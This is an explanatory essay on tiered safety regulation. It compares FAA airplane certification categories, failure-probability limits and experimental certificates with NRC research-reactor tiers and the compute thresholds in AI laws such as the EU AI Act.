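# Regulatory tiers in aviation, nuclear power and artificial intelligence

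## What does it mean to regulate by tier?

Tiered regulation sorts whatever a regulator oversees into classes and gives each class its own duties. Economists have mostly studied the kind that favors small companies. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, used "tiering" for rules that put lighter requirements on smaller firms. Safety regulators sort machines similarly. In the United States, an airplane's size and a reactor's power help determine how much the maker or operator has to prove. Since 2023, governments have also begun to sort artificial intelligence models, chiefly by the amount of computation used to make them.

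A home-built airplane and an airliner are near opposite ends of the American regulatory system. *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires the builder to show that amateurs made more than half of the aircraft, that they did so for education or recreation, and that the aircraft complies with acceptable aeronautical standards and practices. Besides the usual application, the builder provides a registration certificate, a builder's log, photographs or drawings that identify the aircraft, a notarized statement of eligibility and a program letter. The builder receives an experimental certificate, test-flies the airplane under specific limits, and then flies it under looser ones.

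The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases that an airliner's manufacturer goes through. The agency first determines which rules the design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, naming the tests, analyses or simulations that will show compliance. FAA staff inspect the prototypes, oversee flight tests and separately review the factory.

### The parts of a tier system

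Every tier system has a sorting measure, the quantity or fact that determines a thing's class, and a line, the value at which the class changes. Lower tiers are rarely free of rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, uses tiers to decide how often to inspect research reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* explains that the measure is the reactor's licensed power and the line is 2 megawatts. Inspectors complete their program every year at reactors licensed for 2 megawatts or more, and every two years at those licensed for less.

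Most systems also have exceptions. A research reactor that has shut down but whose owner has not begun decommissioning it gets a shorter inspection program on a three-year cycle. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model above the threshold counts by default as posing "systemic risk", but its provider may try to demonstrate that it does not.

Finally, someone has the power to choose the measure and move the line between tiers. The FAA recently used that power on powered-lift aircraft, a group that includes the winged electric air taxis now in development. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) proposed sorting them by weight, passenger seats and whether they carry passengers for pay. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the final policy has four levels and uses only seats and weight. The aircraft had not changed between the two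 versions, but the agency had decided that carrying paying passengers should not by itself bring a stricter standard.

These choices depend on one another. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) ask policymakers to decide which risks they want to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of that metric the risk begins, and what requirements should follow. They add that the cruder the metric, the less costly and permanent the requirements based on it should be, a rule that applies well outside AI. A rough count may justify a notification or a closer look, but costly and permanent duties need a measure closer to the risk.

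### What the two older regulators approve

Congress has charged the FAA with setting minimum safety standards for the design and performance of airplanes. According to the FAA, it also approves airline operations, issues certificates to repair stations, and certifies pilots and mechanics.

The FAA's central document for a new aircraft is the type certificate, which approves the design, including all component parts, and confirms that it meets the applicable standards. For airplanes, those standards are Part 23, for designs with at most 19 passenger seats and 19,000 pounds of takeoff weight, or Part 25, for larger ones. A manufacturer also needs a production certificate to build copies of the design in quantity, and each copy needs its own airworthiness approval before it can fly. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this approval as a document certifying that the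 aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The FAA therefore examines a design in depth once, then checks that the copies match it.

The FAA treats aircraft differently based on what it calls the safety continuum. When it proposed new rules for light-sport aircraft, it described the continuum as rigor that increases with risk, as aircraft become more capable and their operators gain wider privileges (FAA, 2023). In 2004, the agency deliberately placed light-sport aircraft between experimental and normal category aircraft.

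The NRC's basic document is a facility licence, which authorizes someone to operate a reactor and possess radioactive material under conditions specific to that reactor. The people at the controls also need licences. Each must pass a written examination and a hands-on operating test. The operator's licence lasts six years and covers only a reactor at one location, so an operator who moves to another research reactor has to train and pass the tests again.

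In late 2024 the NRC oversaw 31 operating research and test reactors, most of them at universities and colleges. They produce between a tenth of a watt and 20 megawatts of heat. A typical commercial power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts, 150 times as much as the largest of them. A research reactor's lower power limits the harm an accident could do, so the zone for which its operator must plan an emergency response often ends at the walls of the reactor room. Under its graded approach, the NRC sets stricter rules for reactors that pose a greater hazard.

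### Training a model and counting operations

An AI model of the kind these laws address consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each arithmetic step in this process on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

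Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a computer's speed, which engineers express in operations per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A developer would need roughly a thousand of them running for a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand would take a little over five weeks, but the training compute would be the same.

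The figure of 10²⁵ matters because it is the training compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. As *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the Act and comparable regimes attach duties to training compute but not to the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Unlike a reactor's licensed power, which describes the reactor in operation, training compute describes how a model was made. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators.

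### The case for tiers

Two arguments support tiers in any field. A regulator has limited staff and should spend their hours where an accident would hurt the most people. Compliance also has fixed costs, which burden a small operation more than a large one.

The legal scholar Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), put both into a simple model. Complying with a rule costs a fixed amount *F*, for learning the rule and buying equipment, plus an amount *a* for each unit of regulated activity. The benefit to society is *b* for each unit, with no fixed part, because a factory that produces nothing pollutes nothing and no rule can improve on that. For an activity of size *S*, the cost exceeds the benefit when

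*F* + *aS* > *bS*, that is, when *S* < *F* / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose a rule costs each firm a fixed $60,000 plus $10 a unit, and produces a benefit of $40 a unit. The break-even size is then 2,000 units, and the rule is worthwhile for any firm above that size. A firm with 500 units would spend $65,000 to produce $20,000 of benefit, so society would be better off if the regulator exempted it.

Exemption is the crudest form of tiering. A regulator can also vary the duties by tier. In Bradford's example of access for disabled people, a large new building must have elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs, a medium-sized one the lights and signs, and a very small one only the signs. Costs and benefits differ by tier, so the cheaper duties can apply to buildings for which the full set would not be justified. The FAA reasons similarly when it describes the safety continuum as a balance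 between an acceptable level of safety and the burden on society of achieving it.

The evidence on costs broadly supports the premise. Most of the studies that Bradford reviewed found that compliance costs more per unit in smaller firms. More recent American data, however, show costs per employee peaking in mid-sized firms. According to a Fortune article (2024) on one study, firms of around 500 employees spend about 47 percent more per employee on compliance than small firms do, and 18 percent more than large ones. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) attributes a peak of this kind to fixed costs together with tiering. Tiering shields small businesses from many requirements, and large firms can spread the work of specialists over many employees, but mid-sized firms get neither advantage. If that explanation is right, tiers spare small firms but leave the heaviest relative burden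 on firms that have just outgrown the protection.

Bradford's result depends on what "size" means. The law professor Richard Pierce had objected that small businesses cause more than their share of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford answered that some cutoff still makes sense, because the benefit of regulating an activity approaches zero as the activity gets smaller, while the fixed cost stays the same. This holds as long as size is defined by a measure that rises with potential harm, so it doesn't support exempting a small activity that can do great damage.

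### The case against

Regulators often cannot measure harm directly, so they use a stand-in. Bradford suggests that an agency unable to measure each factory's pollution might use sales instead, if sales track output and output tracks pollution. Either relationship can weaken, which makes the stand-in less accurate. The rules for small American airplanes used weight and engine type as stand-ins for performance and complexity, and these worked well for a long time. Then manufacturers began to build light airplanes that were fast and complicated. The FAA (2016) recounts that it tightened the standards in response, and that some of the stricter standards then also applied to simple, slow airplanes. Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013, and the FAA replaced the old divisions with ones based on performance and risk.

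Regulators have less time to notice such a drift in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year, and that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, concede that compute is a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and a cruder one for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

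Thresholds also change behavior, because a firm just below one has a reason to stay there. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* reports this as an unintended effect of tiering, and also finds that tiers can raise the net benefit of regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends several grades of "small", so that the burden does not jump as a firm grows, but more grades mean more thresholds to enforce. Bradford counts the costs of enforcing an exemption, of determining who qualifies and of maneuvering to qualify. When he adds these costs to his model, the efficient cutoff falls, and for some rules no exemption is worth having.

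AI developers could stay under a compute threshold on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including splitting a training run across reporting boundaries and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It adds that regulators rely on the developers' own figures. Heim and Koessler think evasion is harder than this suggests, because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. But their argument assumes the training method stays the same, and distillation changes it.

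### Two comparisons

Regulatory tiers in aviation, nuclear power and AI can therefore be compared in two ways. The first is whether the measure used to sort things into tiers tracks danger, so that things in a higher tier can do more harm than things in a lower one, even as designs change. The second is whether duties increase with danger. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. One regulator might rank reactors perfectly by hazard but inspect them all on the same schedule. Another might set much stricter duties for higher tiers of airplanes but still sort the airplanes by weight after weight has stopped indicating how they perform. Moving the line between tiers would help in neither case, because the first regulator would need different duties and the second a different measure.

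## How much must an airplane's designer prove, and why does it depend on size?

An American airplane design falls under Part 23 only if it has at most 19 passenger seats and weighs at most 19,000 pounds. A business jet with a dozen seats must therefore meet the same Part 25 standards as an airliner if it weighs more than 19,000 pounds.

Part 23 further divides airplanes into four certification levels by how many passengers they can seat. Level 1 covers airplanes for at most one passenger, Level 2 for two to six, Level 3 for seven to nine and Level 4 for ten to nineteen. The count excludes the pilot, so a four-seat family airplane is in Level 2. Each level has a low-speed class, for airplanes whose operating speed limit is at most 250 knots (about 290 miles per hour) and at most 0.6 times the speed of sound, and a high-speed class for the rest. Level and speed class together determine, for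 instance, how steeply a twin-engine airplane must climb after one engine fails. Part 25 has no such levels, although a few of its rules apply only to airplanes with at least a certain number of seats.

### From weight and engines to seats and speed

The older Part 23 divided small airplanes into normal, utility, acrobatic and commuter categories and set many requirements by weight and engine type. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), also called Amendment 23-64, replaced those divisions with the four levels in August 2017, by which time weight no longer indicated how an airplane performed.

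The change grew out of a study that the FAA and the industry began in 2008, which recommended sorting airplanes by performance and complexity. At public meetings two years later, people asked the FAA to go further and cut the cost of certifying simple, entry-level airplanes. The FAA says it treats simple airplanes more lightly because they usually carry few people, so an accident puts few people at risk.

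The number of passenger seats measures that exposure directly. Speed is a rougher guide to performance. The pilot of a fast airplane has less time to react, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. Neither measure accounts for complexity, which the study had also recommended considering. A slow two-seater full of flight computers would still be in Level 1. The FAA deals with complexity in the analysis of system failures, which must be more thorough for more complicated systems.

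Engine type had also become a problem because Part 23 assumed piston or turbine engines, and companies had begun to design airplanes with electric motors or a mix of electric and fuel power. Zee.Aero, a company that commented on the proposal, asked whether the FAA would create a new category for every new configuration. The FAA answered that it planned to bring such airplanes under the new Part 23, except perhaps those that more closely resemble helicopters. The new measures are seats and top speed, so they apply to electric airplanes without amendment.

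The rewrite also replaced many rules about how to design something with rules that state the required result. The designer proposes a "means of compliance", a detailed standard for achieving that result, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. Designers can write their own standards or use those from ASTM International, which develops technical specifications. They can also keep using the old Part 23, except where the rewrite added new requirements.

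The FAA expected the new form of the rules to encourage new technology. Under the old rules, an unusual design often needed an exemption, a special condition or a finding that it was as safe as the rules required, and each took time. An advisory committee reported a prevailing industry view that companies could limit the business risk of certification only by avoiding novel designs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was more wary. It described a case where it believed industry standards had not protected adequately against flutter, a vibration that can break up an airplane in flight. The FAA replied that its own specialists would judge each standard before accepting it.

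The levels reflect the safety continuum, the FAA's view that "one level of safety is not appropriate for all aviation." In the rewrite, the FAA kept the existing level of safety for most requirements and raised it for icing and for loss of control, in which a pilot stalls the airplane or otherwise can no longer direct it. The agency estimated total costs of $3.9 million and total benefits of $27.8 million, about two-thirds from greater safety and the rest from savings in certification. The safety benefits came from the tougher requirements, so they aren't evidence that classifying airplanes by seats and speed works better than classifying them by weight did.

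### The new rules in practice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first years of the new system in *Aviation Certification* (2020). It interviewed FAA engineers in the four of the agency's eight certification offices that handled most of the projects under the new rules. The engineers were unsure how much detail to demand from designers. An ASTM standard did not always correspond to one regulation, so it was hard to tell which parts of a standard showed compliance with which regulation. Staff described their training as too general, and some said that the lack of guidance caused delays and possibly inconsistent decisions.

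GAO also found that the FAA had no measures of whether the rewrite was improving safety, cutting costs or encouraging innovation, and no plan to develop any. GAO made seven recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. In 2022 the FAA accepted an ASTM document that links each regulation to the matching standards, and published a procedures guide for its staff. In April 2026 the FAA gave GAO the last of the guidance, on how engineers should record and resolve their concerns about a design.

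There is still little evidence of how well the new rules work. In March 2025 the FAA told GAO that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for airplanes certified under the new rules. The lack of special conditions and exemptions is weak support for the new rules, because special conditions fill gaps in detailed rules, and broadly worded rules leave fewer gaps. The FAA had no safety results to report because so few of these airplanes were in service. It expected to wait "quite some time" before it could compare their safety record with that of older designs.

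### Climb, fatigue and evacuation

Part 25 generally requires more than Part 23, but how much more varies by requirement. For the largest Part 23 airplanes, the difference is small in how well they must climb if an engine fails after takeoff. Under Part 25, a twin-engine airplane with its landing gear up must be able to climb on the remaining engine at a gradient of at least 2.4 percent, or 24 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels forward. Part 23 requires 2 percent from Level 4 twins and fast Level 3 twins, and 1 percent from slow Level 3 twins and fast Level 1 and 2 twins. The test conditions differ somewhat, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. These requirements don't apply to single-engine airplanes, which can only glide if the engine fails.

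Repeated loads on a metal structure cause fatigue, in which small cracks form and grow. Part 25 requires a damage-tolerance evaluation, in which the manufacturer must show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic structural failure during the airplane's operational life. The manufacturer must also set the inspections needed to prevent such a failure. Part 23 requires every designer to provide inspections or other procedures to guard against loss of strength, but only Level 4 airplanes need procedures that can detect damage before the structure fails.

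The evacuation rules differ most. The manufacturer of an airplane with more than 44 passenger seats must show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. Part 23 requires that the airplane be designed so people can leave quickly, with exits they can find and open, but it sets no time limit.

Evacuation equipment is also an exception to the FAA's usual practice of judging an airliner's systems by probability. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on Part 25, so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate how likely each one is. The FAA therefore requires particular features or reliability tests for slides and emergency lighting.

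### Where one in a billion comes from

For most other equipment, the designer has to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. The FAA starts with the "failure condition," an effect on the airplane or the people aboard caused by one or more failures. For example, losing all the instruments that show a pilot which way is up is one failure condition, whatever faults caused it. A "major" condition significantly reduces safety margins. A "hazardous" one reduces them greatly, or may seriously injure or kill a small number of people. A "catastrophic" one would be expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

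The more severe a failure condition is, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) sets limits for four classes of small airplane, and the FAA circular on Part 25 sets them for larger ones. Each figure below is an approximate upper limit on the average probability per flight hour of a single failure condition.

| Airplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
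|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Class II: typically several piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Class III: typically over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Class IV: typically commuter airplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Part 25 airplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The maximum allowed rate for a catastrophic condition ranges from one per million flight hours to one per billion. If 1,000 light airplanes each fly 100 hours a year, a rate of one per million means a given catastrophic condition would occur in that fleet about once in ten years. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, at one per billion it would occur about once in 330 years.

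Both limits come from the same calculation. Regulators started with an accident rate, took the share due to the airplane's systems, and divided the result by the number of failure conditions that could be catastrophic:

limit per condition = accident rate × share due to systems ÷ number of catastrophic conditions

For airliners, this gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. For the simplest airplanes, it gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶.

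The airliner figures go back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. The new airplane's catastrophic system failures should therefore together occur less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was onerous, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since.

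The FAA based its limits on system failures in small airplanes on the record of single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds. These airplanes had about one fatal accident from operational and airframe-related causes per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. About 10 percent of these accidents appeared to come from system failures, and the agency assumed that an airplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Heavier airplanes had fewer fatal accidents, so their limits are stricter.

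The thousandfold difference in the limits overstates the difference in total risk. Accident rates account for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of 10 comes only from assuming that an airliner has ten times as many ways to fail catastrophically. The limit for all these failures together is one in 100,000 hours for the simplest airplanes and one in 10 million for airliners. Even this comparison is rough, because the British figure covered severe accidents in general and the American one covered only fatal accidents in poor visibility.

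The result is sensitive to the inputs, which are round numbers. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times what the British regulators intended. The small-airplane circular partly allows for this, because an airplane with considerably more than ten such conditions may have to meet stricter limits than its class suggests. The FAA also warns that its Part 25 numbers are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because airliners in service have been acceptably safe when designers use the numbers together with engineering judgment.

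### How a designer shows that a failure is rare enough

No manufacturer can test for a failure that occurs once in a billion flight hours, because that is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Even for small airplanes, the FAA considers the usual certification flights too small a sample to estimate probabilities. Designers instead estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures would occur.

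In an example from the FAA circular on Part 25, a catastrophe happens only if two parts both fail. The first fails once in 10 million hours, so the chance that it fails on a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second, which might be a backup, fails four times in a million hours. Nobody would notice that failure until the next check, and the checks are 1,000 hours apart, so the chance that the part has already failed is as high as 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two chances gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is less than half the limit.

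The FAA nevertheless marks this combination as unacceptable. The probability of a hidden failure of this kind must be no more than 1 in 1,000, however reliable the first part is. Checking the backup every 250 hours would reduce the probability to that limit. Without the limit, preventing a catastrophe could depend entirely on the first part, whose estimated reliability might be wrong.

Under both circulars, no single failure of a system may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, even in the simplest class of airplane. For airliners, the FAA tells designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, no matter how improbable. The wings and other basic structure come under separate rules.

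Software needs another kind of proof because its failures come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code, not from wear. A complex system has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA looks at how carefully the developer worked. It uses development assurance levels, of which Level A is the most demanding. Under the FAA circular on small airplanes, software in a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic typically needs Level C in Classes I and II, Level B in Class III and Level A in Class IV.

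Larger, more complex airplanes also require more analysis. For a slightly modified single-engine airplane with simple systems, the designer may need only a list of possible hazards and an expert review of the design and its installation. For a complex airliner system that could fail catastrophically, the FAA expects a thorough assessment that uses both engineering judgment and calculated probabilities.

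### Two circulars, two ways of sorting

The current Part 25 circular, AC 25.1309-1B, is dated August 30, 2024, and replaced a 1988 edition. It accompanied the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which changed the Part 25 rules. The current circular for small airplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, is dated November 17, 2011, and the FAA lists it as active. Both circulars are guidance, so a designer may propose another method.

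The small-airplane circular predates the rewrite of Part 23 and explains the rules only as of an earlier amendment, 23-62. It remains in use because the FAA still accepts those rules as a means of compliance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Simplified Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment*, which is mainly for small aircraft with conventional systems, also lists it as a related document.

As a result, weight and engine type still matter. The FAA removed them from the main divisions of Part 23 in 2016, but the circular's four classes depend on them. Two airplanes with six passenger seats both belong to Level 2. If one has a single piston engine and weighs 5,900 pounds, and the other weighs 6,500 pounds, the circular would typically put the first in Class I and the second in Class III. The limits for a catastrophic failure in those two classes differ by a factor of 100.

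Engineers can correct some of these anomalies. The FAA says that a single-engine piston airplane with a pressurized cabin, a high cruising altitude and a long range may belong in Class II. A fast one with simple systems and a low stalling speed can stay in Class I. These adjustments take performance and complexity into account, but they depend on the judgment of the designer and the certification office.

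The numerical limits in the table do not change at the line between Part 23 and Part 25, because commuter airplanes already have the same limits as airliners. The large steps are within Part 23, between light piston airplanes and commuter airplanes. Above the line, the limits are the same for every size of airplane, so a failure that would kill 20 people has to be as rare as one that would kill 400.

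### Why the simplest airplanes have to prove less

One reason for the lower limits is that small airplanes carry fewer people. Suppose that a two-seater and an airliner with 200 people aboard both have catastrophic system failures as often as their limits allow, and that everyone aboard dies in each accident. The two-seater would cause two deaths per 100,000 flight hours. The airliner would cause 200 deaths per 10 million hours, which is the same rate. The exact match is a coincidence, because regulators derived the limits from accident records, not the number of seats. A full four-seater would have twice the death rate. Still, the example shows that a very small airplane can have a much higher accident rate than an airliner without causing more deaths per flight hour.

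Cost is another reason. The fixed cost of proving that a system is safe is hardest to recover on designs that sell in small numbers. An electronic display that has to meet airliner standards may cost more than the owner of a light airplane will pay.

The FAA argues that lower standards of proof can make flying safer. Most accidents in small airplanes result from pilots' decisions, often made when the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather, or has too much to do. Moving maps, terrain warnings and better flight displays can help. The agency introduced the four classes in 1999 so that more owners could afford such equipment.

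The figures in the circular show why this could work. If the simplest airplanes have one fatal accident per 10,000 hours and systems cause 10 percent of these accidents, other causes account for 9 × 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents per hour. A new display that adds one catastrophic failure condition at the Class I limit adds 10⁻⁶ per hour. It saves lives overall if it prevents more than about 1 in 90 of the accidents from other causes. A display that prevented 1 in 10 would remove nine times as much risk as it added. Requiring the display to be a thousand times more reliable would eliminate almost all of the added risk, but if the higher price kept owners from buying it, they would lose a much larger benefit.

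The evidence for this is suggestive. According to the FAA, a study of Capstone, its program to demonstrate new avionics in Alaska, found that the four classes significantly improved safety and lowered accident rates. But the agency was assessing its own policy, and its circular gives no figures. Lower accident rates are also stronger evidence that the equipment works than that owners would have gone without it under stricter rules. The circular adds that pilots' training has to keep up with the equipment.

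The main objection is that people in small airplanes get less protection. In the example of the two-seater and the airliner, deaths per flight hour are the same, but each person in the two-seater faces 100 times the risk from system failures. A passenger is no safer because fewer people are aboard. The FAA does not deny the difference. When a union warned that manufacturers might limit seats to escape stricter requirements, the agency replied that any attempt to set "different levels of safety" creates this possibility.

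The affordable-equipment argument only partly answers this objection. It works well for a terrain warning, which prevents accidents and usually does no harm if it fails to sound. It is weaker for a system that can itself cause a crash, such as an automatic control that could push the nose down near the ground, unless the system prevents more accidents than it causes.

The limits are calculated from each class's accident record, so a class of airplanes with a poor record gets a looser limit. This keeps the demands on designers in line with what similar airplanes have achieved, but it does not show that the resulting risk is acceptable. People who fly their own airplanes can decide for themselves whether it is. A passenger who buys a seat on a nine-seat charter flight probably doesn't know that the design met a lower standard than an airliner's, and has to rely on the stricter operating rules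 for commercial flights.

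## What may fly without full certification?

Manufacturers collect much of the evidence for a new airplane's approval through flight tests, so the airplane must fly before the FAA approves it. An experimental certificate makes this legal by allowing an aircraft to fly before anyone has shown that it meets Part 23, Part 25 or any other full design standard. In return, the FAA limits where the aircraft flies, what its operator uses it for and whom it carries.

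A prototype usually needs the certificate only until the FAA approves the design, but an amateur-built airplane can keep one for as long as it flies.

### Purposes and paperwork

Section 21.191 of the federal aviation regulations, in the eCFR's *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*, lists the purposes for which the FAA issues experimental certificates. A company can get one for research and development, including testing new designs, equipment and operating techniques. It can also get one to show that an aircraft complies with the regulations, train its flight crews, or survey the market and demonstrate the aircraft to customers. An owner can use one to exhibit an aircraft at air shows or in films, race it, or fly an amateur-built airplane. The remaining purposes cover certain kit-built and light-sport aircraft.

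The application under section 21.193 is brief. The applicant states the aircraft's purpose and provides photographs or other data that identify it. For an experiment, the applicant also estimates the time or number of flights needed, names the areas where the aircraft will fly, and usually provides drawings or photographs from three angles. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can require any further information it needs "to safeguard the general public." The section does not require an estimate of how often a system will fail or proof that the structure will last.

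### Where the aircraft may go and whom it may carry

Section 91.319, also in the eCFR, sets the operating limits. At first the pilot must stay inside an area the FAA assigns. The aircraft can leave only after its operator has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every maneuver it will perform, and that it has no hazardous characteristics or design features. These flights provide little evidence about fatigue or rare system failures, so much less has been shown about an airplane that has left its test area than about a certified one.

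Unless the FAA authorizes otherwise, the pilot of an experimental aircraft must still fly by day under visual flight rules, which require weather clear enough to see and avoid other aircraft. The operator must also tell everyone aboard, and any air traffic controllers who handle the flight, that the aircraft is experimental. The FAA can add limits, including on who may be aboard.

The ban on paid carriage covers airline and charter flights, shared-ownership programs and several kinds of specialized commercial work, such as crop-dusting. It has an exception for flight training: the owner of an experimental airplane may pay an instructor for lessons in it, as long as nobody advertises the airplane for training or profits from its use. A business that supplies both the airplane and the instructor generally needs a letter from the FAA. The letter normally excludes "discovery flights" and "experience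 flights," so the business usually can't sell pleasure flights as lessons.

Section 91.319 forbids flight over a densely populated area unless the FAA authorizes it, but the FAA often does. According to the Experimental Aircraft Association's guide *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?*, a home-built airplane's operating limits allow such flights in most situations. The pilot may cross a populated area to take off or land, when following air traffic control's directions, or at an altitude from which the airplane could land without endangering people below if the engine failed. The FAA has written that it cannot provide "discrete definitions" of terms such as "densely populated area," so the boundary is vague.

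### One design, from first flight to approval

Suppose a company has built a prototype of a six-passenger airplane. It applies for an experimental certificate for research and development, and the FAA assigns a test area. Separately, the eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas* restricts flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. At this stage the company is still learning how the airplane behaves and may change the design.

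Once the company has shown that the airplane is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics, the pilot may leave the assigned area, for example to fly to another airport. Tests must still take place over water or sparsely populated land. The limits on flying over cities, flying at night and carrying people or goods for pay still apply.

The company next makes the flights that count toward approval. An operator may use an experimental aircraft only for the purpose on its certificate, so the company now needs a certificate that covers showing compliance. On these flights the company shows, among other things, that the airplane and its equipment work reliably. If the airplane is meant to fly at night or in cloud, the company needs the FAA's authorization to test it in those conditions before approval.

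Before the FAA has finished certifying an airplane, the company can get a certificate to use it for market surveys, sales demonstrations and customer crew training. The company must first set up an inspection and maintenance program and fly the airplane for at least 50 hours, or five hours if it is an approved airplane that has been altered. The FAA can reduce either figure if the company justifies the reduction. The flight-hour requirement keeps potential buyers off the earliest and least predictable flights.

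An airplane may next receive a provisional certificate. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.317 Provisionally certificated civil aircraft*, the operator may carry only people who have a proper interest in the operation or whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have authorized. If the manufacturer or the FAA finds that safety requires a change, the airplane may not fly until the manufacturer has made the change and the FAA has approved it. Flights that directly support the type certificate remain under the experimental limits.

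When the company has shown compliance with every applicable requirement, the FAA issues the type certificate. The prototype and every copy still need their own standard airworthiness certificates. If the company holds a production certificate, a new copy qualifies without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it. Otherwise, the company must declare that the copy conforms to the design, and the FAA must inspect it and agree. A prototype that differs from the approved design does not qualify.

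Even a new copy of an approved design makes its first flights without a standard certificate. The manufacturer can test it under a special flight permit, which the FAA also issues for trips such as flying a damaged airplane to a repair shop. The applicant must list any requirements the airplane does not meet, and the airplane must still be capable of safe flight.

Once the copy receives its standard certificate, the limits in section 91.319 no longer apply. A charter company that holds the certificates required for its own operation can then sell seats on the aircraft.

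### Airplanes that stay experimental

An amateur-built airplane leaves its test area in the same way as the prototype, but nobody then has to show that it meets Part 23.

| Limit | New design on its way to approval | Amateur-built airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the assigned test area | Until the operator has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics | The same |
| Avoid densely populated areas | Until it has a standard certificate, unless the FAA allows it earlier | Permanent, with broad exceptions |
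| Fly only by day and under visual rules | Until it has a standard certificate, unless the FAA allows more earlier | Permanent, unless the FAA allows more |
| Tell people aboard that it is experimental | Until it has a standard certificate | Permanent |
| No airline or charter service | Until it has a standard certificate | Permanent |
| Duration of the experimental certificate | Three years at most, renewable | Normally unlimited |

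At the end of each three-year term, the FAA can check whether a company is still working toward what it described in its application. The owner of an amateur-built airplane must have it inspected every year, but that inspection is for wear and doesn't give the FAA an occasion to review the design again.

The certificate also passes to the next owner with the airplane. An airplane qualifies only if its builders worked for their own education or recreation, but a later buyer may have built nothing and know little about how they did it.

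Nearly all fatal accidents in experimental aircraft involve the permanent uses. *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, reports an initial count of 37 fatal accidents for fiscal year 2024: 29 in home-built airplanes, five in experimental light-sport aircraft, two in exhibition aircraft and one in a research and development aircraft. These counts aren't adjusted for flight hours, so they don't show that testing a prototype is safer than flying a home-built airplane.

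Prototypes and home-built airplanes need different justifications for flying uncertified. Flying a prototype produces evidence about a design that many people may later fly in, which helps justify the risk. A home-built airplane mainly benefits its builder and owners, so the case for allowing it depends more on who bears the risk.

### Fatal accidents per flight hour

US passenger and cargo airlines averaged one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours between 2001 and 2017, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculations cited in the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a rate of zero for major scheduled airlines in 2024. But AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* includes a flight by PSA Airlines, a US regional carrier, among the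 fatal accidents of 2025.

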